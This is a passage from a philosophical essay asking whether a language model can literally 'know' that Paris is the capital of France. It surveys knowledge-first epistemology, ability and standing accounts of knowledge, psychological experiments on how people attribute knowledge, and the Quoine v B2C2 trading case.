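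Williamson admits in his retrospective that this combination is consistent, but he objects that nothing natural motivates it. People usually deny that knowing is mental because they think that everything mental is internal, and someone who accepts that beliefs about water depend on the local chemistry has already rejected that view. He adds that those who hope to find a purely internal content in our beliefs have never explained what it would take for two people who differ internally to share such a content.

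### What the view costs

Smith gives a reason for stopping where Fricker does. He asks how someone's mental states could change without any relevant change inside that person, which he calls switching. All the kinds of externalism he discusses allow some switching, but most allow very little. For example, a man secretly moved to Twin Earth would start having beliefs about XYZ only after he had spent a long time there.

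| What depends on the surroundings | Example of a switch | Speed | Where the cause is | How common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about natural substances | Someone unknowingly moves to Twin Earth | Slow | Nearby | Rare |
| Beliefs that depend on how a community uses a word | An American settles in Britain, where "chicory" means a different plant | Slow | Nearby | Fairly common |
| Beliefs about "this" or "that" object | Someone swaps the apple on the table for one just like it | Fast | Nearby | Rare |
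| Seeing that something is so | A perfect hologram replaces a blue cube | Fast | Nearby | Rare |
| Knowing | A shop at home gets a coat of paint while its customer is abroad | Fast | Anywhere | Very common |

Smith uses "nearby" to mean in fairly direct causal contact with the person, so an apple seen on a video call from the other side of the world might count.

In his own example, he knows that his local fishmonger has a blue shopfront, and someone paints it red while he is overseas. If knowing is a mental state, his mental state changes at that moment, although he is thousands of miles away and no information about the change has reached him. Similarly, an astronaut billions of miles from Earth could change his friends' mental states by shaving his head, since they would stop knowing that he has a full head of hair. The change would happen hours before light from the spacecraft could reach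 them. And if France moved its capital tonight, hundreds of millions of people would lose the same mental state at once, without being aware of it.

This need not involve a faster-than-light signal. A woman becomes a widow as soon as her husband dies, however far away he is, and no signal has to reach her. Smith suggests that a defender of the view should stop thinking of a change of mental state as an event inside the person's head. Drayson quotes Williamson making a similar point, "Subjects are in mental states, not vice versa". But becoming a widow is not a change in the woman's mind, and opponents will say that losing knowledge in this way isn't one either.

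Cases involving time raise a harder problem than cases involving distance. Many philosophers, including Williamson, think that a belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Suppose that at 10:00 Smith has a sudden impulse to shave his head, and does so. The impulse could easily have come at 9:40 instead, so by 9:40 his friends' belief that he has hair was no longer safe. If knowing is a mental state, their minds changed at 9:40 because of what he did at 10:00, so the effect seems to come before its cause. A defender can say that something already happening in Smith's brain at 9:40 caused the change, or deny that knowledge requires safety. Smith replies that he needs only some cases in which a lack of safety prevents knowledge.

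Smith does not claim to have refuted Williamson, and he thinks we could get used to this picture of the mind. But his examples answer the complaint that nothing motivates Fricker's position. Someone can accept that our beliefs depend on substances we have dealt with for years, and still think there is good reason to deny that knowing is a mental state, because a stranger with a pot of paint should not be able to change a traveller's mind. This seems to be the best argument against the knowledge-first view. How much weight it deserves depends on whether we expect a mental state to change only when the person is affected.

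### What follows for the Paris sentence

On the knowledge-first view, knowing is a mental state and "knows" expresses a purely mental concept. So if "The model knows that Paris is the capital of France" is literally true in the ordinary sense, the model is in a mental state, and nobody needs to show separately that it believes anything. Someone who accepts this view but thinks machines have no minds must therefore deny that any machine knows anything in that sense, and must treat the Paris sentence as false, figurative, or using "knows" in a technical sense.

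The view can be used to argue in either direction. Someone who finds it obvious that language models know the capital of France could equally conclude that they have minds. Williamson does not rule machines out. He writes that young children, non-human animals and "perhaps robots with AI" can know truths, but he gives no argument that any actual machine does.

Williamson's view also affects what would count as evidence about the model. If the model is in the mental state of knowing that Paris is the capital of France, it would leave that state if the capital moved to Lyon, even if nothing inside the model changed. So inspecting the model's internals could not by itself establish that it knows that Paris is the capital, though it might help show whether the model grasps the proposition.

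He also explains belief in terms of knowledge, reversing the usual order. To believe something, he suggests, is roughly to treat it as if one knew it, especially by relying on it when deciding what to do. Merely believing is "a kind of botched knowing". He conjectures that nothing could have a mind without having a capacity for knowledge. If that is right, a language model that was incapable of knowing anything could not have beliefs of its own.

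## Considering knowledge as an ability or a standing

Some philosophers deny that "knows" reports a state of mind because they think it attributes an ability or a standing. On some accounts, saying that Ada knows that Paris is the capital of France describes what she can do, much like saying that she can swim. On others, it gives her a standing, as when a court accepts someone as an expert witness. Machines have abilities, and people can treat them as authorities, so on these accounts it might be true that a model knows that Paris is the capital of France even if it has no mental states, depending on which abilities or standings count as knowledge.

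### A capacity to get things right

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that "know" and "believe" are dispositional words. Like "fragile", they describe what something can do or tends to do, not what is happening in it now. Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, explains that Ryle took believing to be a tendency and knowing to be a capacity to get things right. Someone who merely believes that the ice is thin tends to say so and to keep to the edge, but is right only if the ice happens to be thin. Someone who knows it is not right by accident. Ryle compares this to a child's ability to tell the time. We say that a child has this ability only if the child regularly reports whatever time the clock shows, not if the child announces times at random and one happens to be correct.

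Ryle thought that no single kind of act was the exercise of knowledge. A skater who knows that the ice is thin might keep to the edge, warn a friend or simply worry. Longworth, following John Hyman and Michael Kremer, reads Ryle as describing one capacity, to do whatever one does *in the light of the fact*, rather than a bundle of unrelated capacities. Acting in the light of a fact is a way of doing things, as acting carefully is.

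John Cook Wilson, an earlier Oxford philosopher, agreed that the knowledge people keep while they sleep is a capacity. But he took it to be a capacity for one particular conscious event, which he called apprehending, or roughly, being aware of a fact. Aristotle had made a similar point by comparing knowledge to sight. Sight is the capacity to see, and it produces nothing, though we could hardly move about without it. On this view, knowledge likewise helps us act, but to exercise it is to be aware of the fact.

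Longworth thinks Ryle's followers could accept part of this. If the skater momentarily can't recall that the ice is thin, its thinness is not her reason for keeping to the edge. Acting in the light of a fact may therefore require being conscious of it. He leaves open which of the two capacities is knowledge.

The choice matters for a machine because Cook Wilson's capacity presupposes a mind. Exercising it is a conscious event, so on his view a language model that is never conscious would know nothing. In *Oxford Realism* (2024), Longworth reconstructs an argument for Cook Wilson's view that knowing is wholly mental. If knowing guarantees that one is right, it must make a difference to how things are from one's own point of view, so it is at least partly mental. If it also has no parts, it can't be only partly mental.

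Ryle's definition does not mention consciousness, and a language model can also take his clock test. A model that answered "Paris" for every country would be like the child who announces random times, whereas one that gives the right capital for each country has some capacity to get capitals right. But naming capitals is only one of the things a person can do in the light of the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

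### Acting for the reason that something is so

Hyman turned Ryle's idea into a definition on which someone knows that p exactly when they can do something for the reason that p. "Do" includes thinking and feeling as well as acting. *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, Buckareff's (2016) review of Hyman's 2015 book of the same name, gives Hyman's example of James, who went to church because it would please his mother. Hyman holds that this explanation implies James knew it would please her. If going would not have pleased her, James's mistaken belief might still explain why he went, but the fact that it would please her could not, because there would be no such fact.

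A case from Jennifer Hornsby shows that a true belief is not enough either. A normally reliable friend tells Edmund that the ice in the middle of a pond is thin. The friend has no idea whether it is, and only wants to keep him away from the middle. Edmund keeps to the edge, and by chance the ice is thin. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but the fact that the ice is thin is not his reason for keeping to the edge. On Hyman's account, he is unable to act for that reason because he doesn't know that the ice is thin.

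Hyman also uses the account to explain why knowledge is worth having. Plato observed that a traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. In *The road to Larissa*, Hyman (2010) argues that we can't explain why knowledge is worth more than true opinion while we think of knowledge as a kind of belief. On his view, only the traveller who knows can take the fact itself as a guide.

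Williamson objected that a person whose eyes are open can do things because their eyes are closed, since they can close them and would then know that they were closed. But they don't know now that their eyes are closed, because their eyes are open. Hyman replied that nobody can do things because their eyes are closed unless their eyes are closed. Longworth offers a case that avoids this reply. It is raining, and a man who hasn't noticed could easily glance out of the window. He might seem able to do things because it is raining, though he doesn't know that it is. Hyman could say that the man has only the ability to acquire that ability. The same distinction applies to a language model with a search engine. Before it looks up last night's football score, it can find out the score but doesn't know it.

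*Is Knowledge the Ability to ϕ for the Reason That P?* (2014) gives a harder objection, using Gettier cases in which the fact itself causes the belief. Suppose Ada drives through a district full of fake barns, happens to see the only real one, and heads for it to shelter from a storm. Many philosophers would say that she doesn't know it is a barn, since she could easily have been looking at a fake. But she does seem to be heading there because it is a barn. If so, a fact can be her reason for acting even though she doesn't know it, and Hyman's definition counts too much as knowledge. Hyman would have to say either that Ada does know or that her reason is not that it is a barn. Neither answer is absurd, since people disagree about whether she knows.

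Whether a machine could qualify depends on what acting for a reason involves. Hyman allows that anything with "functionally differentiated parts" can act, so a machine can be an agent. But "because" does not always introduce an agent's reason. "Edmund stops skating because he is drunk" may mean that drink has made him unable to skate, or that he has noticed he is drunk and decided to stop. Being drunk is his reason only in the second case. A thermostat that turns on the heating because the room is cold is like Edmund in the first case. Suppose a language model planning a trip to the French parliament books a hotel in Paris. It would be more like Edmund in the second case if it also used the fact that the parliament is in Paris in quite different tasks, and changed the booking on learning that the parliament had moved. Someone who thinks that only things that want or care about an outcome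 can have reasons would require more than this.

### Bennett and Hacker on the grammar of "knows"

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2022; first published in 2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker deny that knowing is a state and treat it as more like an ability. They base this on what they call grammar, meaning the rules for using words so that they make sense. Ordinary mental states, such as being anxious or in pain, last for a stretch of time and can vary in intensity. A phone call may interrupt Ada's anxiety and sleep may end it, but she still knows that Paris is the capital of France during the call and while she is asleep.

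Unlike anxiety, knowing continues through sleep, but so does believing. Hacker concludes that believing is not a mental state either. Anyone who counts believing as a clear example of a mental state therefore has reason to reject the argument.

Bennett and Hacker also accuse neuroscientists of what they call the mereological fallacy, which is to ascribe to a part what can sensibly be ascribed only to the whole. Neuroscientists commit it, they argue, when they write that the brain knows, believes or decides. On their view, Ada knows the capital of France, but her brain doesn't. Schaal (2005), in *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience*, reports their conclusion that neuroscientific theory is still largely dualistic, even though neuroscientists equate the mind with the workings of the brain. Neuroscientists have replaced Descartes's thinking soul with a thinking brain inside the body.

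The fallacy about parts does not apply to the Paris sentence, which is about the whole model, though it would apply to a claim that the numbers inside the model know that Paris is the capital. But Bennett and Hacker also argue, following Wittgenstein, that we learn psychological words by applying them to living human beings, and that these words make sense only when applied to things that behave sufficiently like human beings. They say that computers do not follow rules, and that people build them to produce the same results as someone who follows the rules correctly. Bennett and Hacker would therefore regard the Paris sentence as a figure of speech at best.

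The appeal to behaviour is weaker against language models than against brains. A brain does nothing that resembles answering a question, whereas a language model can answer one, correct itself and explain what it meant. Bennett and Hacker can reply that a person who knows something shows it in many other ways, most of which need a body and a life. The dispute is then about how closely a system's behaviour must resemble a person's for it to count as knowing something, and the rules for using "knows" don't specify this precisely.

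*Do Brains Think?* defends Bennett and Hacker against John Searle's charge that they reduce the mind to behaviour. It argues that the best objection to their view comes from W.V. Quine, who denied that we can sharply separate rules of language from beliefs about the world. People once used "planet" for certain wandering lights in the sky, and calling the Earth a planet would have made no sense to them. Astronomy gave them good reason to change how they used the word. Discoveries about machines might likewise give us good reason to apply "knows" to them, so the present rules for using the word can't permanently settle whether it applies to machines.

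### Whether the ability is mental after all

An opponent may say that the ability to act for reasons is itself a mental capacity. Stones can't act for reasons, and the obvious explanation is that they have no minds. Hyman's own terminology in *How knowledge works* (1999) gives this objection some support. He calls the concept of an individual's knowledge "psychological", to distinguish it from the social concept we use when we talk about the state of knowledge in fruit-fly genetics.

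Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, develops Hyman's account by suggesting that a mental state underwrites the ability, though not always the same kind. Her knowledge that the pangolin is endangered rests on a belief. Her knowledge that she is drinking her coffee, when she is doing so on purpose, rests on an intention. If she finds that she has picked up someone else's cup, she puts it down as well as revising her opinion, because the mistake was in what she did.

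The reply is that an ability differs from whatever gives a thing that ability. Sugar can dissolve in water because of its molecular structure, but calling it soluble does not describe that structure. Similarly, saying that Ada can act for the reason that Paris is the capital does not describe the state that makes her able to do so. Hyman also separates the intellectual side of human action, which includes reasons and knowledge, from the psychological side, which includes desires and intentions.

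This reply may save the claim that knowing is not itself a mental state, but only if "mental state" has a narrow meaning. Ryle regarded believing as a disposition too. If believing can be both a disposition and a mental state, so can knowing, unless there is some reason to treat a tendency such as believing differently from a capacity such as knowing.

The reply also doesn't show that something without a mind could know things. In Campbell's examples, the ability rests on beliefs and intentions. If it can't rest on anything else, then anything with the ability is in a mental state, and the Paris sentence would imply that the model is in one, even though the sentence attributes only an ability. Someone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to describe how a thing could act for reasons without believing or intending anything, which the example of sugar's solubility doesn't do.

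### Reporters, parrots and thermometers

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars argued that when we say a person is in a state of knowing, we are placing that state in "the logical space of reasons", not describing it. We are treating what the person says as something they can back up with reasons. Similarly, when we call a banknote legal tender, we are saying what its holder may do with it rather than describing the paper.

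Sellars imagines that Jones reliably says "This is green" when he is looking at something green. Others can infer from his words that something green is there, just as they can infer the temperature from a thermometer. On what Sellars calls the thermometer view, this reliability would be enough for knowledge. He objects that Jones must also recognise the authority of his own report, by knowing that such remarks are reliable signs of green things in normal conditions. So nobody can know one thing by observation without knowing other things too. This seems to make it impossible to acquire any observational knowledge, since Jones would need earlier observations to learn that his remarks were reliable. Sellars answers that Jones can now remember earlier occasions and cite them as evidence, even though he did not count as knowing anything at the time.

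Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, keeps the contrast with thermometers but drops the requirement that Jones know he is reliable. He imagines a parrot trained to squawk "that's red" at red things, and a human reporter who makes the same noise on the same occasions. The reporter, unlike the parrot, can tell what follows from the claim and what would be evidence for it. Brandom says that without this understanding the parrot has no belief, and so no knowledge. The same is true of a toddler who says "The house is on fire", while his seven-year-old sister knows that the family should get out and that smoke in the kitchen would be evidence of a fire.

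In Brandom's terms, someone who calls Ada a knower does three things:

1. attributes a commitment to her, in place of belief;
2. attributes an entitlement to that commitment, in place of justification; and
3. undertakes the same commitment, in place of truth.

Suppose Ada seems to see a candle in a dark room and claims that it is ten feet away. Beth knows that Ada is looking into a mirror and that there is no candle behind it. Beth may accept that Ada is entitled to her claim, but she will not make the claim herself, so she will not say that Ada knows. On this account, truth is not a further feature of Ada that Beth has to detect. Likewise, someone who says the model knows that Paris is the capital of France is also vouching for that claim. The account explains what people do when they ascribe knowledge, but it leaves open when they are right to do so.

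A language model does much better than the parrot on Brandom's test, since it can usually say what follows from Paris being the capital and what would count against it. It is less clear that the model undertakes commitments. We can hold a schoolteacher to what she said yesterday, but a model may drop a correct answer as soon as a user objects, and it often starts the next conversation with no record of the last. One could reply that people also give way under pressure, and that a model with a lasting memory could stand by its claims.

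Brandom's standing presupposes a mind of some kind. *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing* (Brandom, 2026) divides the capacities that make up our minds into sentience and sapience. Sentience is awareness in the sense of being awake, which we share with cats, and sapience is understanding. Thermostats and land mines respond reliably to things but have neither. A knower needs sapience, so a machine that qualified as a knower would have at least that part of a mind. The distinction does not settle whether a machine could have sapience without sentience.

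### Informants and sources of information

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig started by asking why people have a concept of knowledge. People use the concept heavily; Hannon, a philosopher at Nottingham, notes that "know" is one of the ten most common verbs in English, and that linguists count it among the few words with an equivalent in every human language. Craig's answer is that everyone needs true information and must often get it from others, so any community needs a way to pick out good informants. In the simplest case, a good informant is someone who is likely to be right about the matter, and whom the inquirer can both reach and recognise as likely to be right.

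Craig distinguishes informants from mere sources of information. An informant tells the inquirer something, and can cooperate by seeing why the inquirer wants to know and adding what else might help. A tree whose rings show its age is a mere source. A person can also be a mere source, as when a host sees a guest arrive dripping wet and infers that it is raining. On Craig's account, "knows" grew out of the need for informants, though it now also applies to people who are no use as informants, such as a spy who will never talk.

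A float switch is only a source of information, even though it knows the water level in the information sense. A language model is harder to classify. It answers a question and may add that the French parliament also meets at Versailles on rare occasions, if that seems relevant to the trip. This looks like what an informant does. But Craig thought of informants as people who share a purpose with the inquirer and tell things deliberately. If these features are essential, the model is an informant only if it has purposes, and so something like a mind.

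The answer may be different if what matters is the need that the concept of knowledge serves. A traveller who wants to know where the French parliament sits needs a reliable answer, and may not care whether its source has purposes. People might therefore extend "knows" to language models simply because they consult them as they would an informed friend. Used this way, the word would mark a model as a good source of answers without implying that it has a mind.

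## Checking the accounts against how people attribute knowledge

Craig's explanation of why people have a concept of knowledge is hard to test, since nobody can rerun human history. But psychologists can test related questions, including which animals keep track of what others know, how early children do so, and whether adults work out what a person believes before deciding what she knows. If knowing consists of believing plus other conditions, we might expect people to attribute knowledge by first attributing a belief and then checking the other conditions.

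Nagel argues that people don't attribute knowledge that way. She also points out that psychologists who study how we understand other minds routinely list knowledge among the mental states. She knows of no article in their field that claims it isn't one.

### Dominoes and hidden food

Children talk about knowing before they talk about thinking. Nagel cites a database of over 200,000 remarks by English-speaking children up to age six. "Know" was the main verb in 70% of their statements about what people know or think, and "think" in 26%. Researchers have found the same order in Mandarin and Cantonese. These counts are weak evidence by themselves, because people often use such verbs in set phrases like "Know what?", which don't attribute a mental state to anyone.

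In a 1986 experiment by Hogrefe, Wimmer and Perner, two children looked into a domino box and saw picture dominoes. One child left the room, and the other watched someone replace the dominoes with something unexpected. The experimenters then asked the child who had stayed whether the absent child knew what was in the box now, and what the absent child would say was in it.

| Age | Right about whether he knows | Right about what he will say |
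|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 6% |
| 4 | 81% | 44% |
| 5 | 88% | 76% |

If children decided that someone lacks knowledge by attributing a belief to him and seeing that it was false, they should find the two questions about equally hard. Critics reply that the first question offers only two answers, so a child who guesses will often be right. But children still struggle with the second question even when they only have to choose between two pictures. Guessing also can't explain why the three-year-olds did worse than chance on the first question. Nagel attributes such errors to young children's general tendency to credit others with too much knowledge.

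None of this conflicts with the view that knowledge entails belief. Nagel compares attributing knowledge to the way monkeys recognise members of their own species. Every member is a mammal, but a monkey doesn't need the concept of a mammal to recognise one.

Chimpanzees seem to track knowledge too. In 2001 Hare, Call and Tomasello tested this using the fact that a low-ranking chimpanzee will not challenge a dominant one for food. A subordinate watched someone hide food while a dominant animal either watched or didn't. The experimenters then released both, giving the subordinate a short head start so that it couldn't simply react to its rival. Subordinates preferred to go for the food when the dominant had not seen where it was. They also stopped avoiding the food when a different dominant replaced the one that had watched, so they were keeping track of who had seen what.

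A sceptic can say that the subordinate has only learned a rule about behaviour, that dominant animals go for food they have recently had in view. Nagel replies, drawing on Fletcher and Carruthers, that an equally simple rule would let chimpanzees predict that a *mistaken* rival will go to where the food was before someone moved it in the rival's absence. Yet chimpanzees fail tests that require this prediction, though they pass closely matched tests about knowledge with the same equipment. If they were only learning rules, it is hard to see why they would learn one and not the other.

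### Whether it is knowledge that they track

In *Knowledge before Belief* (2021), Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues extended this case with evidence from monkeys, infants, patients and adults, and concluded that representing what others know is more basic than representing what they believe. The evidence from monkeys fits this conclusion well. Rhesus monkeys that saw a person watch an object go into one of two boxes looked longer when she reached into the wrong one, as if surprised. When the object had moved while she was looking away, they looked equally long whichever box she reached into, so they seemed to have no expectation about where she would reach. The evidence from great apes is less clear, since three sets of studies suggest that some apes can represent false beliefs, though researchers dispute how to interpret the results.

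Monkeys and infants might be tracking something simpler than knowledge, such as what others can see. Phillips and colleagues therefore look for four marks of knowledge: it is factive, it is more than true belief, other people can have it when we lack it, and it doesn't depend on any one of the senses.

The third of these has some of the best support. In one experiment, chimpanzees and bonobos could tell that a human competitor saw which of two containers held food, but they could not see which one it was themselves. The experimenters then swapped the containers in full view of everyone. The apes preferred to take food from the container the competitor reached for, as they should if they took the competitor to know something they did not. Human infants also search where an adult points when they can't have worked out the object's location themselves.

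To test whether animals distinguish knowledge from true belief, experimenters took food out of a container and put it straight back while a person's view was blocked. The person's belief about where the food was remained true, but partly by luck. Apes and monkeys did not predict that the person would act on that belief. Many children aged four to six made a similar mistake about a boy called Maxi. His sister took his chocolate from the red cupboard, ate some, thought of putting it in the green one, and then put it back in the red one. The children failed to predict that Maxi would look in the red cupboard.

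Phillips and colleagues take these failures as a sign that children have a real concept of knowledge, one that excludes lucky true beliefs. But a child would make the same mistake by following a cruder rule, that anyone who missed the last move will get it wrong. Adults who deny that Maxi knows where his chocolate is can still see that he will go to the right cupboard.

The evidence about the senses is mixed. Rhesus monkeys steal food from people who can't see it and from people who can't hear them coming. Phillips and colleagues cite a study in which chimpanzees took account of both sight and hearing, while Nagel cites another in which they ignored what a competitor could hear.

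Adults are also quick to judge what others know. Phillips and colleagues asked people to read short stories and decide, as fast as they could, whether a character "knows" or "thinks" something. People were faster with "knows", whether the answer was yes or no. The same was true in French, where the verb for thinking is more common than the verb for knowing, so familiarity with the word can't be the whole explanation. In separate studies, Turri and Buckwalter asked people about several features of a character's situation. The best predictors of whether people attributed knowledge were whether they considered the statement true and whether they thought the character should base a decision on it. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, whether people said that the character *thought* it was true did not help predict their answers.

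Phillips and colleagues suggest that we keep track of what others know mainly to learn from them about the world. This supports Craig's account, which also starts from the need for good informants. It also means the evidence from psychology doesn't obviously favour the knowledge-first view over the view that "knows" marks a standing.

### Objections to the psychological case

A published reply, *Do knowledge attributions involve metarepresentation just like belief attributions do?* (2021), makes this difficulty explicit. Metarepresentation is representing another creature's representation of the world, as when we think Maxi believes his chocolate is in the red cupboard. The reply argues that we may be able to attribute knowledge without doing this, and perhaps without attributing any mental state. A chimpanzee might keep track of which rivals have had contact with which pieces of food, much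 as it might keep track of which rivals are near the tree. If so, attributing knowledge is easier than attributing belief because it requires less understanding of minds.

Defenders of the psychological case can point out that chimpanzees predict what a rival will do in new situations by combining what it knows with what it wants. Beliefs and desires work together in this way in people, which is one of the main reasons for calling these states mental. But the reply is right that being simpler is different from being mental, and most of the experiments test only for simplicity.

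In *What Does Knowledge Explain?*, Butterfill (2013) accepts that Nagel may be right to call knowledge a mental state, but rejects her claim that the ability to recognise beliefs depends on having a concept of knowledge. He says that she uses the evidence about children selectively and that further findings complicate the picture.

Pierre Jacob questions how much knowledge explains about action. In *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?*, he considers Mara, who wants to open her front door, and Jane, who wonders whether Mara is right about where her key is. If Bob, whom Jane trusts, says that Mara knows where it is, Jane will be less inclined to doubt Mara. But knowing where her key is doesn't guarantee that Mara will open the door, because someone may have changed the lock. This doesn't refute Nagel, since no single belief or desire guarantees success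 either. But it suggests that when we say someone knows something, we are often telling others whom to rely on, and only indirectly predicting what that person will do.

### Steve and the cylinders

Bricker, in *The Neural and Cognitive Mechanisms of Knowledge Attribution*, looked for evidence in the brain of a belief stage in knowledge attribution. Thirty-two people in Turku, Finland, saw cartoons of a man called Steve sitting at a table with up to three cylinders on it. Sometimes a partition hid the back of the table from Steve, but not from the participants. Steve's boss had told him that there were never any cylinders he couldn't see, so he always thought he could see them all. In each of four tasks, participants saw 150 pictures and pressed the space bar when a picture met that task's condition.

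| Task | Press when | Estimated time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | there are two cylinders | 703 milliseconds |
| Belief | Steve thinks there are two | 789 milliseconds |
| Knowledge | Steve knows there are two | 789 milliseconds |
| True belief | Steve thinks there are two, and there are | 849 milliseconds |

The knowledge task took the same time as the belief task, while the true-belief task took longer. If people attributed knowledge by attributing a belief and then checking that it was true, the knowledge task should have taken longer too. The experiment was small, but any real difference between the knowledge and belief tasks is probably below about 14 milliseconds.

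Bricker also recorded electrical activity at the scalp. One peak, the P3b, appears about 300 to 500 milliseconds after someone sees a picture they have to classify, and tends to be smaller when the brain is also busy with something else. It was smaller in the belief and true-belief tasks than in the truth and knowledge tasks. Bricker's explanation is that it takes effort to suppress our own view of the table, which we must do to work out what Steve believes, but we need that view to work out what he knows, because we have to check whether he is right.

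This second result is less secure than the first because rare targets also produce a larger P3b, and participants had to press the bar for 25% of the pictures in the knowledge task but 44% in the belief task. Bricker points out that the truth and belief tasks had equally common targets and still differed, so rarity can't explain everything. But he admits that rarity may explain some of the difference between knowledge and belief, the comparison that matters most here.

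Both results could also reflect a shortcut. Before the experiment, participants learned that Steve knows how many cylinders there are only when he can see the whole table, so they could have done the knowledge task by pressing when they saw two cylinders and no partition, without thinking about Steve at all. Bricker replies that a later wave of activity, which other researchers have linked to thinking about minds, appeared in the knowledge task but not in the truth task. This is some evidence against the shortcut, but it depends on knowing what the wave indicates, and the wave's form has varied from study to study.

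### From how we see knowledge to what it is

Even if people attribute knowledge directly, as they attribute wanting or seeing, it doesn't follow that knowing is a mental state, because they may be wrong about what they are attributing. Nagel accepts that this inference needs an argument. She argues that we test theories by how well they predict and explain, and that treating people as knowers does both well. When Janet puts her phone in her bag, we expect her to look for it there because she knows where it is. We could say instead that she merely believes it is there, and consider the possibility that someone has stolen it, but this would usually make our predictions worse. Anyone who generally trusts our ordinary understanding of other people should therefore accept that knowledge is a mental state.

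Bricker, in *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)*, agrees with the conclusion but not with this argument for it. A method can predict things well without being right about their nature. For example, people who bet on whichever tennis player they have heard of do surprisingly well, but being good at tennis does not consist of being famous.

His own argument uses a principle that he calls neurocognitive parity. Philosophers often use judgments about cases as evidence of what knowledge is. For example, they reject the traditional analysis because people judge that Smith doesn't know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Bricker says that if such a judgment is evidence about the structure of knowledge, the process that produced it must reflect that structure too. The argument then runs:

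1. When people make simple judgments about what others know by perception, their brains treat knowledge as a mental state in its own right.
2. Those judgments are evidence about the structure of knowledge.
3. Judgments are evidence about the structure of knowledge only if the processes behind them reflect it.
4. So the processes behind these judgments reflect the structure of knowledge.
5. So knowledge is a mental state in these cases.

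The third premise is doubtful. Most people can recognise water by its look and taste. Their judgments about which things are water helped chemists discover that it is made of hydrogen and oxygen, since chemists had to know which samples to test. But the process of recognising water does not reflect its composition. Bricker could reply that knowledge has no hidden composition and that our judgments are the only evidence we have about it, but someone who thinks analysing knowledge is more like chemistry will not accept that.

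The first premise also goes beyond the experiments. They suggest that people can attribute knowledge without first attributing belief, but people could do this and still treat knowledge as something other than a mental state. Bricker claims only that knowledge is *sometimes* a mental state, because the timing and brain studies so far cover simple perceptual knowledge. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France is usually not simple perceptual knowledge, even for a schoolteacher.

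Both arguments also face the problem of which natural tendencies to trust. It seems natural to think of mental states as inside people, so it seems odd that a distant event could change one. Nagel treats this as an illusion, like the feeling that some inner push keeps a thrown ball moving, which persists even in people who know better. She may be right, but if our intuitions can mislead us about where mental states are, they can presumably also mislead us about which states are mental.

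A similar problem arises with the requirement that what is known be true. In *Knowledge as a (non-factive) mental state*, Bricker mentions experiments in which many people, including academics outside philosophy, attributed knowledge of falsehoods, even when the researchers controlled for loose uses of "know". Most philosophers set those attributions aside. If they are entitled to do so, opponents of the knowledge-first view can ask why they must defer to people's other attributions of knowledge. Bricker had hoped that dropping the truth requirement might stop distant events from changing a person's mental state, but found that it didn't, because knowledge depends on the outside world in other ways too.

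The psychological evidence therefore counts most strongly against the claim that we work out what others know by first working out what they believe. It gives some support to the view that "knows" is not a compound concept. It is much weaker evidence about the state of knowing, and someone who already finds the traditional analysis convincing could accept all of the evidence.

### What people say about machines

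In the experiments with children, animals and cartoon figures, the knower always has eyes and a point of view. A language model has neither, so we can't assume that people who say it knows that Paris is the capital of France think of it the way they think of Steve.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer tested how far people treat an artificial agent like a human one. They gave 513 participants a story in which an agent knowingly risks causing serious harm. The agent was a person, a group such as a company, or a robot controlled by AI, and the harm either happened or didn't. Participants attributed similar mental states to all three and gave them broadly similar ratings for wrongness and blame. They blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it didn't, which Stuart and Kneer interpret as reluctance to excuse the humans responsible.

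Stuart and Kneer also gave participants the chance to say that the robot only "knew", in inverted commas, and participants were generally unwilling to do so. This is evidence that such attributions are not just figures of speech, but it doesn't show which literal sense people had in mind. A float switch literally knows the water level in the information sense. A participant might also think that the robot really knew about the risk because it had calculated it, and have no view about whether it believed anything.

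News writers seem more careful than these results might suggest. A team including Jeanine Aune and Jo Mackiewicz of Iowa State University searched more than 20 billion words of news articles for mental verbs used with "AI" and "ChatGPT". The most common verb with "AI" was "needs", which appeared 661 times, and the most common with "ChatGPT" was "knows", which appeared only 32 times. Many uses of "needs" were hardly mental, since AI can need data the way a car needs petrol.

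The low count for "knows" may reflect journalistic style as much as what writers think, since people often say things in conversation that an editor would remove. Verb counts can also be a misleading measure of how often people attribute minds to machines. "ChatGPT knows the capital of France" and "ChatGPT knows what you did yesterday" each count once, though the second sounds much more like a remark about a person.

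### A court looks for someone who knew

Judges sometimes have to decide whose knowledge counts when only programs were involved at the time. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software that Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had largely designed.

In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut its exchange off from outside market prices, and most of the usual orders disappeared. Quoine's software then began closing the positions of two other customers, buying the currency ether for them at the best price available. The offers it found came from B2C2's program. Lacking market data, that program had fallen back on a price Boonen had written into it, ten bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

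Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake, because the two customers would never knowingly have paid such a price. Under Singapore law, whether one side's mistake can undo a contract depends largely on whether the other side knew about the mistake. B2C2's program had made the trades, and no human at the company knew about them when they happened. The trial judge said that such programs have no mind of their own and only do what people have programmed them to do.

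The majority of the Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, including what he knew when writing the program and anything he learned later, up to the moment of the contract. They asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and intending to take advantage of that. They found that he had not, so the contracts stood. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

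The judges needed a person whose state of mind the law could judge, so they considered Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the software. They didn't have to decide whether a program can know anything in the ordinary sense. They could take this approach because the program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, and because Boonen had chosen the price himself. If a trading agent built on a language model offered ether at the same price, there might be no such choice to examine. Its developers would know how they had trained it, but they might know nothing about ether.

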